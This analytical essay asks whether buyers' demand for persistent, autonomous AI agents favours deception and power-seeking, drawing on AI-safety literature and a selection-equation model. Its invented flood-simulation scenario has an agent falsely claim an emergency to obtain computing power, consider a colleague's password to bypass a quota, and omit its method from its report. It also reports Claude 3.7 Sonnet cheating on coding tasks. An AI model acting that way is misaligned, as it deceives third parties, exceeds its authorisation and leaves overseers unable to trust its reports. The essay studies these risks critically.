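# Market demand for AI agent capabilities that deception and power-seeking also require

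## The question and the terms it uses

An AI agent is an AI model that has tools and a goal and takes a series of actions with little or no step-by-step instruction. Companies sell agents for uses such as software engineering, research, customer service and online purchasing. Customers have reason to want an agent that understands its situation, keeps going when something blocks it, obtains the resources a job needs and works towards its goal without supervision. Writers on AI risk say that an AI system would need much the same abilities to deceive people strategically or gain power that nobody meant it to have. This overlap raises the question of whether buying decisions push AI development towards deception and power-seeking or only fail to guard against them.

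### An invented task

Suppose an engineering firm owes a city a flood simulation by 8 a.m. on Monday, and on Friday afternoon it finds that its servers are too slow. An engineer gives an agent access to the firm's cloud account, purchasing system and email, tells it to secure enough computing capacity to meet the deadline while spending less than $20,000, and goes home.

The agent will do better work if it knows something about its circumstances. The cloud account is live, so an order spends real money. The agent's session will end, so it should leave notes for the next one. The engineer will not read email before Monday. This kind of knowledge also includes which purchases trigger a review, which actions leave no log, and whether the task looks like a test.

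A firm's AI agent places an order with a cloud provider, which refuses it because the firm has reached its quota. An agent that stops there is of little use. A persistent one tries another region, applies for a higher quota and asks a second provider for a price. But the firm's finance department may have set the quota on purpose, and the agent could also get round it by using a colleague's password from a shared folder.

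The customer wants an agent that can acquire processors, because that is the job here. The agent would cause trouble if it took too many resources or kept them too long. It might reserve three times the machines it needs as insurance, or keep administrator rights after the simulation ends. The firm benefits because the agent can work over a weekend without anyone approving each step, but this also means nobody is watching when the plan departs from what the engineer wanted.

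Suppose, finally, that the second provider keeps a reserve for emergencies and asks applicants for their reasons. The agent falsely writes that a flood is under way. The provider supplies the machines, the simulation finishes on time, and Monday's summary to the engineer mentions only "a second supplier". The engineer sees a finished simulation and a bill under budget, just as if the agent had been honest.

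### How developers make an agent

*International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an international panel of experts, describes how developers build a model in stages. They first train it on very large amounts of text and other data, which gives it broad knowledge of the world. They then refine it, in part by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or an automatic check scores the result, and the training makes the model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high score. In the flood case, a check might test only whether enough machines were running by the deadline, so an honest request and a false emergency would earn the same score.

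Next, a company that builds a product on the model writes a system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before the user's first message. The company also adds software that lets the model keep notes, call tools and carry out plans. The customer then sets the goal and the permissions. Commercial demand could act at any of these points, through the tasks developers choose for training, the wording of the system prompt, or how much access customers grant.

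### The four capabilities

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, including whether someone is training, testing or using it, and its ability to act on that knowledge. *Taken out of context* (2023), a paper on measuring situational awareness in language models, adds that the knowledge must be self-locating. Brad Pitt could know various facts about Brad Pitt without knowing that he is Brad Pitt. Likewise, a model could know a lot about how developers test models of its type but never apply that information because it does not know that it is one of them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) treats situational awareness as something researchers can test through behaviour, and warns against confusing it with awareness in the philosophical or psychological sense.

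*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses the related term "strategic awareness". An agent has strategic awareness if it understands the world well enough to work out how gaining or losing power would affect its plans. Such an agent could say, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. The flood task is more or less a direct version of the question about computing power.

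Persistence means continuing towards a goal after errors, refusals or obstacles, often by finding another route. *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead uses the word for a system's ability to keep running when people try to shut it down. It includes the kind of persistence customers want under "agentic capabilities", which include reaching goals "in spite of obstacles".

Resource acquisition means obtaining money, computing power, access rights or help that an agent did not have at the start. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code through which makers of the most advanced models can meet duties under the EU's AI Act, classes access to tools and computing power as "affordances", separate from what a model can do. The firm's cloud account is an affordance because the engineer supplied it at the start, while the second provider's machines count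 as acquired resources.

Autonomous goal pursuit means planning and acting towards an outcome over many steps without human approval of each. Carlsmith's "agentic planning" is a similar concept, in which a system uses a model of the world to make plans and carries them out to reach an objective. A thermostat does not qualify, nor does a program that only writes a business plan on request. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, does qualify, but it has no strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the game. A system can therefore have one of these capabilities without another, and market demand for them could differ.

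### The harmful behaviours

Strategic deception means deliberately misleading people to serve the system's goal. An agent that reports the wrong price because it misread an invoice has not deceived anyone in this sense. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines strategic deception as inducing false beliefs in humans or other models in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. "Deliberately" need not imply that the system is conscious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves that question open and defines deception, like situational awareness, by observable outputs and their effects. The goal need not be a bad one either, since the false emergency serves the engineering firm, which wanted the machines.

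An AI schemes when it deceives people to conceal aims that its developers did not intend. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of incidents outside the laboratory, defines scheming briefly as "covert misalignment", where misalignment means that a system's goals differ from the intentions or interests of its developers or deployers. By that definition, openly misaligned conduct is only "scheming-related". The false emergency is not scheming as it stands, because the goal behind it is the customer's. Monday's summary is harder to classify because the agent uses it to hide from the engineer a method that the engineer might have forbidden. It would count as "covert misalignment" on a broad reading of the term but not on a strict one.

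Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines a schemer more narrowly, as a model that behaves well during training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs. A model that feigns good behaviour only to score well on its current task is not a schemer in this sense. Any claim that a system is scheming has several parts, which *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) separates: the system has goals that diverge from those of humans, it tends to pursue them on its own, it knows of the divergence and hides it, and it knows that it is an AI people can train and takes steps to influence the training.

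Power-seeking means gaining or keeping influence, resources or freedom from correction in ways the people in charge did not intend. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that runs an electrical grid. Because of a flaw in its objectives, it sends electricity to one town and neglects another during certain storms. This is harmful and unintended, but it is not power-seeking. The AI would be power-seeking if it hacked into extra computers to improve its calculations, or resisted removal from the grid.

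The word "intend" is important here, but Carlsmith defines it loosely. He counts behaviour as unintended even if a designer thought it likely, did not want it and deployed the system anyway. This matters when customers buy an agent whose faults they know. His examples include gaining access to "additional computing resources", which is what the engineer ordered. Whether an agent has sought power therefore depends on what the people in charge had authorised as well as on what the agent did. Overreach is a wider term that covers any action beyond what the user authorised. An agent that writes to the city on its own initiative to ask for more time has overreached without gaining any power.

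### Four links

The claim that customers' purchases lead towards deception and power-seeking has four parts, and researchers can test them separately.

1. The demand link: customers reward the capability.
2. The development link: that reward changes what developers build.
3. The requirement link: strategic deception or power-seeking requires the capability.
4. The likelihood link: building more of the capability makes the harmful behaviour more likely, not only possible.

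Any of these links could fail while the others hold. Customers might value persistence while developers train for something else. Or developers might build it for their own purposes, such as automating their research, and would have done so without any customers. If every link holds except the likelihood link, market demand produces the abilities needed for deception without safeguards against it, but does not make deception more likely. The requirement link matters less to the charge than it may seem, because training for sales could teach a model to lie even if lying required no new ability.

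People easily slide from the requirement link to the likelihood link, because both connect a capability with a harm. A prerequisite is something a behaviour cannot occur without, and that is all it is. Write C for the capability and D for the deception that requires it. Then

P(D) = P(C) × P(D | C),

where the last term is the chance of deception in a system that has the capability. Suppose, with invented figures, that one agent in five can tell when nobody is checking its work, and that 4 per cent of those agents mislead the customer on a given job. The overall rate is 0.8 per cent. Suppose that later four agents in five have the ability, but only 1 per cent of them mislead. The rate is still 0.8 per cent. More of the prerequisite brings more of the harm only if the last term does not fall to match.

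That last term reflects a propensity, which is how often a system does something when it could do otherwise. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies the distinction to loss of control, where propensities concern how often and why AI systems use capabilities that undermine control. The European Commission's chapter also divides its list of risk sources into capabilities and propensities. The capabilities include autonomous operation, long-horizon planning and a model's ability to reason about itself, and the propensities include "power-seeking". Deception appears on both lists, as an ability and as a tendency to use it.

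Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. In the usual model of a test, the chance of success rises steadily with ability:

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. For a propensity they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

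P ∝ σ(a(θ − L)) × σ(a(U − θ)).

For a tendency, success is most likely when θ lies between a lower limit L and an upper limit U, since a system can have too little of the tendency or too much. A reckless gambler and a person too timid to take any risk both do badly. As U goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the one for ability.

Persistence shows why the distinction between ability and tendency matters for agents. It involves both the ability to find another route and the tendency to keep looking for one. An agent with too little of this tendency gives up at the first quota error, while one with too much tries to use the colleague's password. A buyer who checks only whether the simulation was ready on Monday will notice too little persistence but not too much. To that buyer, persistence seems like an ability, and more of it always seems better.

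Capability and propensity do not produce harm without an opportunity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names the deployment environment as a further factor, meaning the access and permissions that people give a system and the importance of what it can reach. Customers control much of this. Uuk and colleagues drew their list of properties from published accounts of how control might fail. They treat the properties as necessary contributors but do not combine them into one estimate, because nobody has validated a model for doing so.

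### Indifference and selection

If buyers never learn that an agent got its machines by claiming a false emergency, they neither reward nor punish the lie. Such lies then stay as common as training made them, unless something connects them with sales. In direct selection, buyers reward the trait itself. A firm might renew a contract because it likes that the agent talks its way past a queue. In correlated selection, buyers don't value the trait, but it comes with one they do value. Agents that finish more jobs might also lie more often, and the firm pays for the finished jobs. Carlsmith compares this to people who want tables and get flammable ones because flammable wood is the cheapest material.

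Counter-selection is pressure against a trait, such as deception, that arises when buyers, developers or regulators penalise it. For example, a provider that discovers an agent's lie might ban the firm using the agent, and the firm might then switch to another one. Evidence that buyers dislike deception does not show that it will become rarer, because other forces can favour it in the same product at the same time. Buyers must also be able to detect the deception and trace it to the product they bought.

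### What each kind of evidence can test

Usage records, product documents and surveys are evidence about the demand link because they show what customers buy, do and say they want. They provide little evidence about the harmful behaviours themselves, since a customer who wants finished work has not asked for an agent that ignores quotas. Product documents are also evidence about the development link because they describe what developers chose to build and advertise.

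In a training experiment, a researcher rewards a model for sales or completed tasks and compares how it behaves before and after training. The comparison can show whether such rewards change the model's behaviour and whether deception increases with success. Because the researcher chose the rewards, the experiment cannot show that competition leads developers to use them.

Whether deception or power-seeking requires a given capability is mostly a theoretical question, since it concerns what the behaviour consists of. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025), for instance, names strategic reasoning and situational awareness among the prerequisites of scheming. Experiments can also help if researchers can remove a capability and see whether the behaviour stops.

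Tests of finished agents measure propensity most directly. Researchers put an agent in a situation where a lie or an unauthorised step would help, and count how often it lies or takes that step. Comparing weaker agents with stronger ones then gives some evidence about the likelihood link, although the agents will differ in more than the capability of interest. For any such study, Uuk and colleagues ask whether it measures the property it names, whether it covers all of that property, and whether the result carries over to real use. Situational awareness makes the last question harder to answer, because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

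Incident reports come from real use, so they do not have that problem. They can show that a behaviour occurs when paying customers use an agent and how those customers responded, which is evidence about counter-selection. They seldom show why the agent acted as it did, and they do not give the total number of jobs, so ten reports might come from a thousand jobs or from a billion.

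## Why buyers' choices might favour these capabilities

A company that wants help from AI could buy a system that only gives advice instead of an agent. In the flood case, such a system would compare cloud providers and recommend one, and the engineer would place the order. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called this kind of system "tool AI" in 2011. He wrote that tools and agents both work out which action would score best on some measure, but a tool then displays the answer while an agent acts on it. He expected tools to be the usual form of advanced AI, since programmers can separate the calculation from the action in nearly all software. Google Maps, for example, scores several routes and shows the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another.

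Buyers have a reason to pay for persistence or autonomy only if agents outperform tool AIs. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents are better both at getting things done and at thinking.

### The cost of waiting for a person

Branwen's argument about action starts from Amdahl's law, a rule in computing about how much one slow step limits the speed of a whole process. If a person's approval takes up a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. For example, if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in high-frequency trading, faster software can at most double the overall speed. A trading firm cannot accept that limit, so its software acts without waiting for approval, which also makes it hard for people to step in when the software goes wrong.

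The incentive to remove human approval grows as the AI improves. Suppose, hypothetically, that an AI takes 60 minutes to do a job and a person then takes 10 minutes to approve it. Removing the approval cuts the total from 70 minutes to 60, a small gain. If the AI becomes ten times faster and approval still takes 10 minutes, removing it cuts the total from 16 minutes to 6, which makes the process about 2.7 times as fast.

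Human involvement may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where people teamed up with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, and later the humans picked among moves that the programs suggested. From about 2007, by Branwen's account, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. He also thinks buyers want advice only as a means to a result, such as profits for an investor. He concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

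How widely this applies depends on how many jobs resemble chess or trading. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, accept that a person can add little to a chess program. They argue that such cases are rare because most work does not require fast reactions or long calculations at high speed. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast parts narrowly and people keep control of the whole. But in the flood task, the delay comes from waiting for approval. The engineer could approve an order in a minute, but will not see the request until Monday. An agent that can act without approval avoids a weekend's delay, even though the job does not require superhuman speed.

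### Agency as a way of learning

Branwen also argues that agents do better at purely intellectual work, because a system that can choose what to look at learns more from the same effort. Suppose all points on a line are red to the left of a hidden boundary and blue to the right. A system that receives the colours of random points needs on the order of 1/ε of them to locate the boundary to within a fraction ε of the line's length. A system that picks its own points can check the midpoint, discard the half that doesn't contain the boundary, and repeat, so it needs only about log₂(1/ε). For an accuracy of one part in a thousand, that is roughly ten points instead of a thousand.

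Learning by trial and error brings similar gains in harder problems. Developers first trained AlphaGo to predict the moves of human players, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that had never occurred in human games. A data set of random robot-arm movements would probably include no successful grip, since a grip takes a long sequence of precise movements. A robot that can try its best guess, see what happens and try again makes progress. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) makes the related claim that agency is a core element of how AI systems become more intelligent, and adds that the features that make it useful for learning also make it risky.

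Branwen also offers a short proof. An agent can always decline to act and merely report its answer, so everything a tool can do is among the things an agent can do. If T is the set of strategies open to the tool, A the larger set open to the agent, and V the value of a strategy, then

max V over A ≥ max V over T.

The best agent therefore never does worse than the best tool. As Branwen notes, this assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help.

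That assumption matters a lot because the larger set A includes the colleague's password and the false emergency, and whether an agent has learned to leave those alone is the point in dispute. The proof also compares the best possible systems on a single score, while a customer chooses among products that have prices and make mistakes. Much of the learning argument concerns choices such as which examples to study or how long to compute. A program can choose which photographs to have labelled without having a bank account or any concept of how power would help it. The argument is good evidence that developers will let systems make choices during training, but much weaker evidence that they will sell systems that act in the world for days without supervision.

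Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, treat agency as independent of intelligence and as something regulators could measure and limit directly. If Branwen is right, limiting agency would also reduce intelligence somewhat. Nobody has settled by how much, and the downside of tightly controlling capable systems depends on it.

### Three incentives in Carlsmith's report

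Carlsmith makes a broader economic case in his report on power-seeking. He gives three reasons why people might build systems that combine agentic planning with strategic awareness.

The first reason is that these abilities are useful. Creating and selling a product, running an experiment and winning a military campaign all involve using a model of the world to choose actions that lead to a preferred outcome, often in new circumstances with little room for trial and error. Strategic awareness is close to a basic ability to understand what is going on, deal with other people and notice ways to reach an objective. For a business plan, those ways include using sources of real power, such as money and influence.

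With the available techniques, building an agent may also be the cheapest way to automate a task that does not require one. Many useful tasks have little training data, so a developer may do better to train one general system that picks up new tasks quickly than to automate them one by one. Developers also train models on huge amounts of internet text, and Carlsmith points out that this is a poor way to keep a system ignorant of its own strategic situation.

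Finally, planning and awareness may appear as by-products. Training a system hard enough on a task such as text prediction might produce internal planning that nobody asked for or can easily detect. A system might work out a strategically important fact from harmless information. Several modules might also function together as an agent, though no one designed them to.

Carlsmith counts all three as "incentives". In that sense, there are incentives to make the flammable tables in his example even if customers would pay as much or more for tables that resist fire. Customers' spending can therefore encourage traits they don't want. A customer might not care whether an agent understands when it is unsupervised, but still pay for one that does because that understanding came with the general knowledge the job required.

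He gives the most weight to usefulness, and says it would be a substantial comfort if agents were not uniquely useful. He gave an 80 per cent chance that there would be strong incentives to build such systems once they became feasible. In 2021, he could still point out that most AI did not plan or understand its situation, a hint that the economy might not need systems that did. That hint no longer holds. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists agents announced by OpenAI, Microsoft and Google in 2025, and attributes the announcements to user demand and investor enthusiasm. Announcements are a poor measure of what people buy, and the usage records in a later section are a better one.

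### When a task does not need an agent

Carlsmith is wary of his own main argument because people often assume that an AI system will need the same abilities humans use to do a task, and in his view the track record of such claims is "quite poor". It was unclear whether AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft very well, did any high-level planning, though one might have expected the game to require it. Self-driving cars operate without much of a general picture of their surroundings. Similarly, a naive observer would credit a squirrel that buries nuts for the winter with a plan.

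Even where a job needs planning, no single component has to do all of it. Carlsmith imagines automating the work of a chief executive with several separate systems. One proposes plans, a second predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides an approved plan into tasks. None of these systems is trying to maximise the company's earnings, and people could do some of the steps as a check.

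Eric Drexler built a general picture of AI on this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task, including the service of developing new services. In his view, such a collection could do everything a single superhuman agent could, without being such an agent. Branwen, who disagrees, summarises the economic claim as a bet that narrow tools will win despite the benefits of agency. Drexler does not deny that people may build dangerous agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a critical post, quotes him saying that concerns about agents are "assumed, not debated" in his work.

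But a modular system can still be an agent as a whole. In Carlsmith's example, the combined system plans strategically for the company because its designers built it to. Modularity improves safety by giving people places to look in and intervene, but by Branwen's arithmetic, companies have a reason to save time at those same places. Modules may also fit together badly. According to the discussion of *Decomposing Agency*, a post on splitting agents into parts, awareness of a situation, goals and the ability to carry out plans depend on each other in advanced systems. Parts that developed together should therefore work better than parts from different sources, though nobody knows how much better.

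In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman divide AI systems by time horizon. Short-term systems produce something that people can judge on its own merits, such as a program or a bridge design. Long-term systems pursue strategies over years, and nobody can assess the value of those strategies until they play out. Barak and Edelman expect an AI engineer to be far more useful than an AI chief executive.

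The world becomes unpredictable at long range. Sophisticated weather models far outperform simple ones over a few days, but their advantage fades at longer ranges. The cognitive scores of Swedish men at their army entrance examinations offer a possible parallel. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. If running a company depended mainly on raw ability to process information, executives would be expected to come from the very top of the scale. This evidence is suggestive at best, since little can be inferred from human scores about a machine with abilities far outside the human range.

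The other reason concerns training. In reinforcement learning with a reward only at the end, each step may lead to a dead end. If that happens with a probability of 5 per cent at every step, a system gets through 10 steps about 60 per cent of the time and through 100 steps about 0.6 per cent of the time. The signal that training depends on shrinks exponentially with the horizon:

P(reaching the end) = (1 − d)^H,

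where d is the chance of a dead end at each step and H the number of steps. Developers can soften this by rewarding partial progress or starting from a model that rarely takes a wrong turn, but both have costs.

Barak and Edelman's "short-term AI" is a broad category that includes systems that drive cars and execute trades. Its breadth matters more to the question of what buyers encourage than either reason does. The flood simulation, with its Monday deadline and a bill that anyone can check, is a short-term task in their sense, and it rewards all four capabilities. Their argument therefore gives grounds to doubt that customers will pay for AI systems with ambitions that span years, but almost none to doubt that they will pay for persistence, resource acquisition and autonomy over a weekend.

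### Agents against people with tools

Customers choose between an agent and their own staff equipped with tools, so an agent outperforming people without tools is little evidence that customers will choose it. Kokotajlo (2022), in *Why agents are powerful*, argues that agents will eventually outperform people with tools too. He describes an agent as a loop that plans, acts to obtain more data and resources, uses them to plan better, and repeats this until it has enough to achieve its goal. Because knowledge, money and power help with almost any difficult goal, he expects developers who select only for power and generality to end up with agents, unless they do something "clever and costly" to get something equally powerful that is not an agent.

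Kokotajlo thinks better tools would not keep the human team competitive, because agents can use the same tools. He compares a person with a capable, helpful agent to a passenger in a car. A dirt bike uses its rider's strength, but a passenger in a more powerful vehicle contributes only the choice of destination.

This argument depends largely on the words "in the limit". It describes a time when AI does every part of the work faster and better than people, and most purchases take place before then. Kokotajlo calls his theory "a beta version at best". He later joined Narayanan, Kapoor and others in writing *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), which describes AI as mostly tool-like until strong general AI arrives. So the two camps disagree less about what buyers choose now than about how long AI will remain mostly tool-like.

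In some kinds of work, AI may never do much better than people. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how accurate anyone's forecasts can be. Even if they are right, a buyer might choose an agent that only matches a professional team, since it could cost far less.

The engineer in Kokotajlo's loop wanted the agent to obtain only enough machines for one simulation, and set a $20,000 limit for that reason. An agent that kept accumulating resources because they might be useful later would be a worse product. Buyers therefore have reason both to favour agents that can acquire resources and to limit how they use that ability, provided that the buyers notice when an agent exceeds the limit.

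### Buyers who want control

Narayanan and Kapoor think that buyers will insist on such limits. They write that poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". Their example is a robot sent to a shop to get paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owner will switch it off and its maker will have to redesign it. Organisations give a system consequential work only after it has proved itself in less critical work, so one that takes orders too literally would fail long before it could do serious damage.

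They do not expect a person to approve every step. Like Branwen, they think that either the person would end up approving steps without scrutiny or the system would lose to a less safe competitor. But they see many forms of control between step-by-step approval and none at all, including audits, real-time monitoring, automatic cut-offs and the principle of "least privilege", which gives a system only the access its task requires. That principle would have prevented the flood agent from opening the folder with the colleague's password.

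The main evidence in *AI as Normal Technology* comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a strong safety culture and the best safety record, did well. Cruise deployed more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. The paper treats the link between safety and success as causal. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) still describes Waymo as the market leader in the United States. But the sample is only four companies, including Tesla, whose case was still open, and in the clearest case, Cruise, a regulator imposed the penalty. *AI as Normal Technology* does not show that passengers avoided Cruise because they had compared its accident rate with Waymo's.

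Two further difficulties concern how buyers learn what they are getting. The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, replies that adoption has mostly bypassed institutions. Doctors and lawyers began using chatbots on their own initiative, without a committee first testing the systems on less important tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that greater capability does not automatically bring greater reliability. Reliability here concerns whether a system behaves the same way each time, copes with unusual conditions, recognises when it is likely to fail and fails without severe consequences. A customer who tries an agent on ten jobs learns a good deal about its capability, but very little about how bad its rare failures are.

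### What an economy without agents might give up

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, estimates what a society would forgo by doing without autonomous agents. Its model assumes that economic growth depends on new ideas, and that new ideas depend on the number of researchers. The report compares "Tool World", where AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them, with "Agent World", where AI systems can do the work themselves and anyone with enough computing power can make more of them. The simulations cover 2025 to 2045 and use many different values for the uncertain quantities.

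On average, Agent World's economy grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World's and was about 3.6 times as large by 2045. The median gap was 2.6 points, which would make an economy roughly two thirds larger if it held steady for twenty years. The averages are higher because Agent World became several orders of magnitude larger in some runs. Tool World came out ahead in about 2 per cent of simulations, when agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce. Sytsma also estimated that the benefits of staying with tools, such as safety or stability, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP to make up for the lost growth, depending on attitudes to risk.

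As he acknowledges, the set-up determines the direction of the result, because the model ties Tool World, but not Agent World, to the growth of the human population. The model also assumes that agents are safe and aligned and that the transition costs little, so it gives an upper bound on the benefits. It shows why governments and investors might find it hard to forgo agents, but not that an individual customer gains from autonomy on a particular job.

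Economic incentives may not fully explain the push towards autonomy either. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) attribute the field's preference for automating human work partly to these incentives and partly to the intellectual culture of computer science. They argue that AI could develop in other directions, such as making teams of people more capable. To the extent that they are right, developers build autonomous systems because they want to, and buyers take what is available.

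### How sales can change a trait

So far the arguments concern abilities that customers want. To see what happens to traits that customers do not want, it helps to treat the market as a population of agents in which some sell better than others. George Price published a general equation for such populations in 1970, in a paper on biological evolution:

change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / mean w + E(wΔz) / mean w.

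Here z is the amount of some trait, such as overreach, in each type of agent. The sales weight w is how much of that type customers buy in the next period for each unit in use now, and "mean w" is its average across types. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of sales and trait. To calculate it, we multiply each type's difference from the average weight by its difference from the average trait, then average the products. It is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to sell better. Δz is the change in the trait from one version of an agent to the next, and E is the average over all types, so E(wΔz) gives more weight to changes in agents that sell well.

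The equation is true by arithmetic. The new average of the trait is E(w(z + Δz)) / mean w, and subtracting the old average leaves the two terms on the right. The equation therefore cannot prove that sales cause anything, but it separates buyers' choices among existing agents (the covariance term) from changes to the agents between versions (the term with Δz). The second term stands for developers' deliberate changes, although it also includes accidental ones.

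This example uses four types of agent, equally common at the start, with the invented scores below. Average overreach is 1 and average persistence is 2.5. We assume for now that developers change nothing, so the term with Δz is zero.

| | Persistence | Overreach | Sales weight: buyers ignore overreach | Sales weight: mild penalty | Sales weight: stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
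| Agent B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent C | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Agent D | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean overreach, weighted by sales | | | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Mean persistence, weighted by sales | | | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

If buyers care only about persistence, each agent's weight equals its persistence. The covariance of weight and overreach is then 0.75 and the mean weight is 2.5, so average overreach rises by 0.75 / 2.5 = 0.3. Overreach spreads even though no buyer values it, because the most persistent agent also oversteps most. This is correlated selection, as in the flammable table example, whereas persistence itself rises by direct selection.

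The result depends entirely on the association between persistence and overreach. If the four agents had overreach scores of 0, 2, 2 and 0, the same purchases would leave the average at 1. Buyers would then neither spread overreach nor suppress it, which is what the claim that markets "only fail to guard against" deception implies. Later sections cover experiments and tests of whether the two traits go together in AI agents.

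Counter-selection requires buyers to penalise overreach, and a penalty can be real without being large enough. The weights in the table follow a simple rule:

w = persistence − c × (overreach − 1),

where c says how much buyers dislike a unit of overreach compared with how much they like a unit of persistence. With c = 1, the mild penalty, average overreach still rises by 0.1. With c = 2 it falls by 0.1. In general the change is 0.3 − 0.2c, so buyers have to mind a unit of overreach more than one and a half times as much as they value a unit of persistence before it starts to decline. A survey could truthfully report that customers dislike overreach while their purchases make it more common.

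In the last row of the table, where the penalty is stronger, average persistence also falls, from 2.5 to 2.4, because buyers turn away from agent D. As long as the two traits occur together, buyers can hardly get more of one and less of the other just by choosing among existing products.

Developers can also lower average overreach by changing a product. Suppose buyers go back to ignoring overreach, but the maker of agent D reduces its overreach from 2 to 1 without making it less persistent. The term with Δz is then −0.4, which outweighs the 0.3 increase from sales, so average overreach falls to 0.9. This one correction to the most popular agent lowers overreach as much as the stronger penalty did, and persistence still rises to 3.0. A careless update that raised D's overreach by 1 would instead add 0.4 to the average.

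The covariance in the equation would be the same if buyers actively liked overreach and bought in the same proportions, so it cannot by itself distinguish direct selection from correlated selection. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to compare the sales of agents that are equally persistent but differ in overreach.

### Natural selection and deliberate design

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection needs only a population whose members vary, pass on their traits and differ in success because of those traits. He thinks AI systems can meet these conditions, since developers produce many variants and copy and build on the ones that do well. In his account, competition between companies, and between armed forces, pushes them to hand more decisions to AI and spend less on safety, because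 those that hold back fall behind.

Selection tends to favour traits that help a lineage spread, even at the expense of others. Among AI systems, Hendrycks expects these traits to include deceiving people, gaining power and being hard to remove. They could spread without the systems hating anyone. If such systems came to exceed human abilities, people could lose control of their future. He thinks people can resist this process by carefully designing the systems' objectives, constraining their actions, and creating institutions that reward cooperation.

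One objection is that AI development is not much like natural evolution. Mutations are undirected, whereas a few firms design the leading models, inspect each version and decide what to release. One update can change every copy of a product, as with agent D. With so few designers, the term with Δz could easily outweigh the covariance, so that AI agents' traits would depend mainly on what those firms intend.

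The reply is strong against the idea that selection must win, but sales can influence what developers intend. A firm that sees agent D outsell its own product may copy D's training methods and get the overreach along with the persistence. Designers also control only what they can measure and correct. *Aren't AIs just tools?* recounts that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated on programming tasks, though neither the company nor its users wanted it to. Hendrycks's argument therefore depends on how strict the competition is and how good developers are at removing traits they dislike, both of which can change from year to year.

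### Harms that buyers do not count

Buyers penalise overreach only when they notice it and it harms them. If buyers apply the stronger penalty in the table (c = 2) but notice only half of each agent's overreach, the effective penalty is 1. The weights are then those of the mild penalty, and average overreach rises by 0.1 instead of falling. These buyers would have to notice more than three quarters of the overreach for the average to fall.

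Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this problem to grow. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, but verifying the result takes people's time, which is in fixed supply. The first widely adopted AI products produced output that a person could check in seconds, such as chat replies, images and short pieces of code. As companies automate longer and more consequential tasks, they move into what the paper calls the "Runaway Risk Zone", where automation is cheap but verification is unaffordable. Agents there can meet every measured target while violating what people wanted but did not measure. The engineer who sees a finished simulation and a bill under budget on Monday morning is a small example.

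Even a company that could check an agent's work may have no reason to. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a thorough check costs $500 and that one job in a hundred goes wrong in a way the check would catch. If such a failure costs the company $20,000, its expected loss is $200 per job, so it saves money by not checking. If the failure also costs outsiders $80,000, the total expected loss is $1,000 per job, and the check would be worth twice its price. Catalini and colleagues call the resulting damage a "Trojan Horse" externality, because firms that deploy unverified agents keep the gains and pass on the risk. In the flood case, the engineering firm got its machines and would buy the same agent again, while the harm from the false emergency falls on whoever has a real emergency that weekend and finds the provider's reserve empty.

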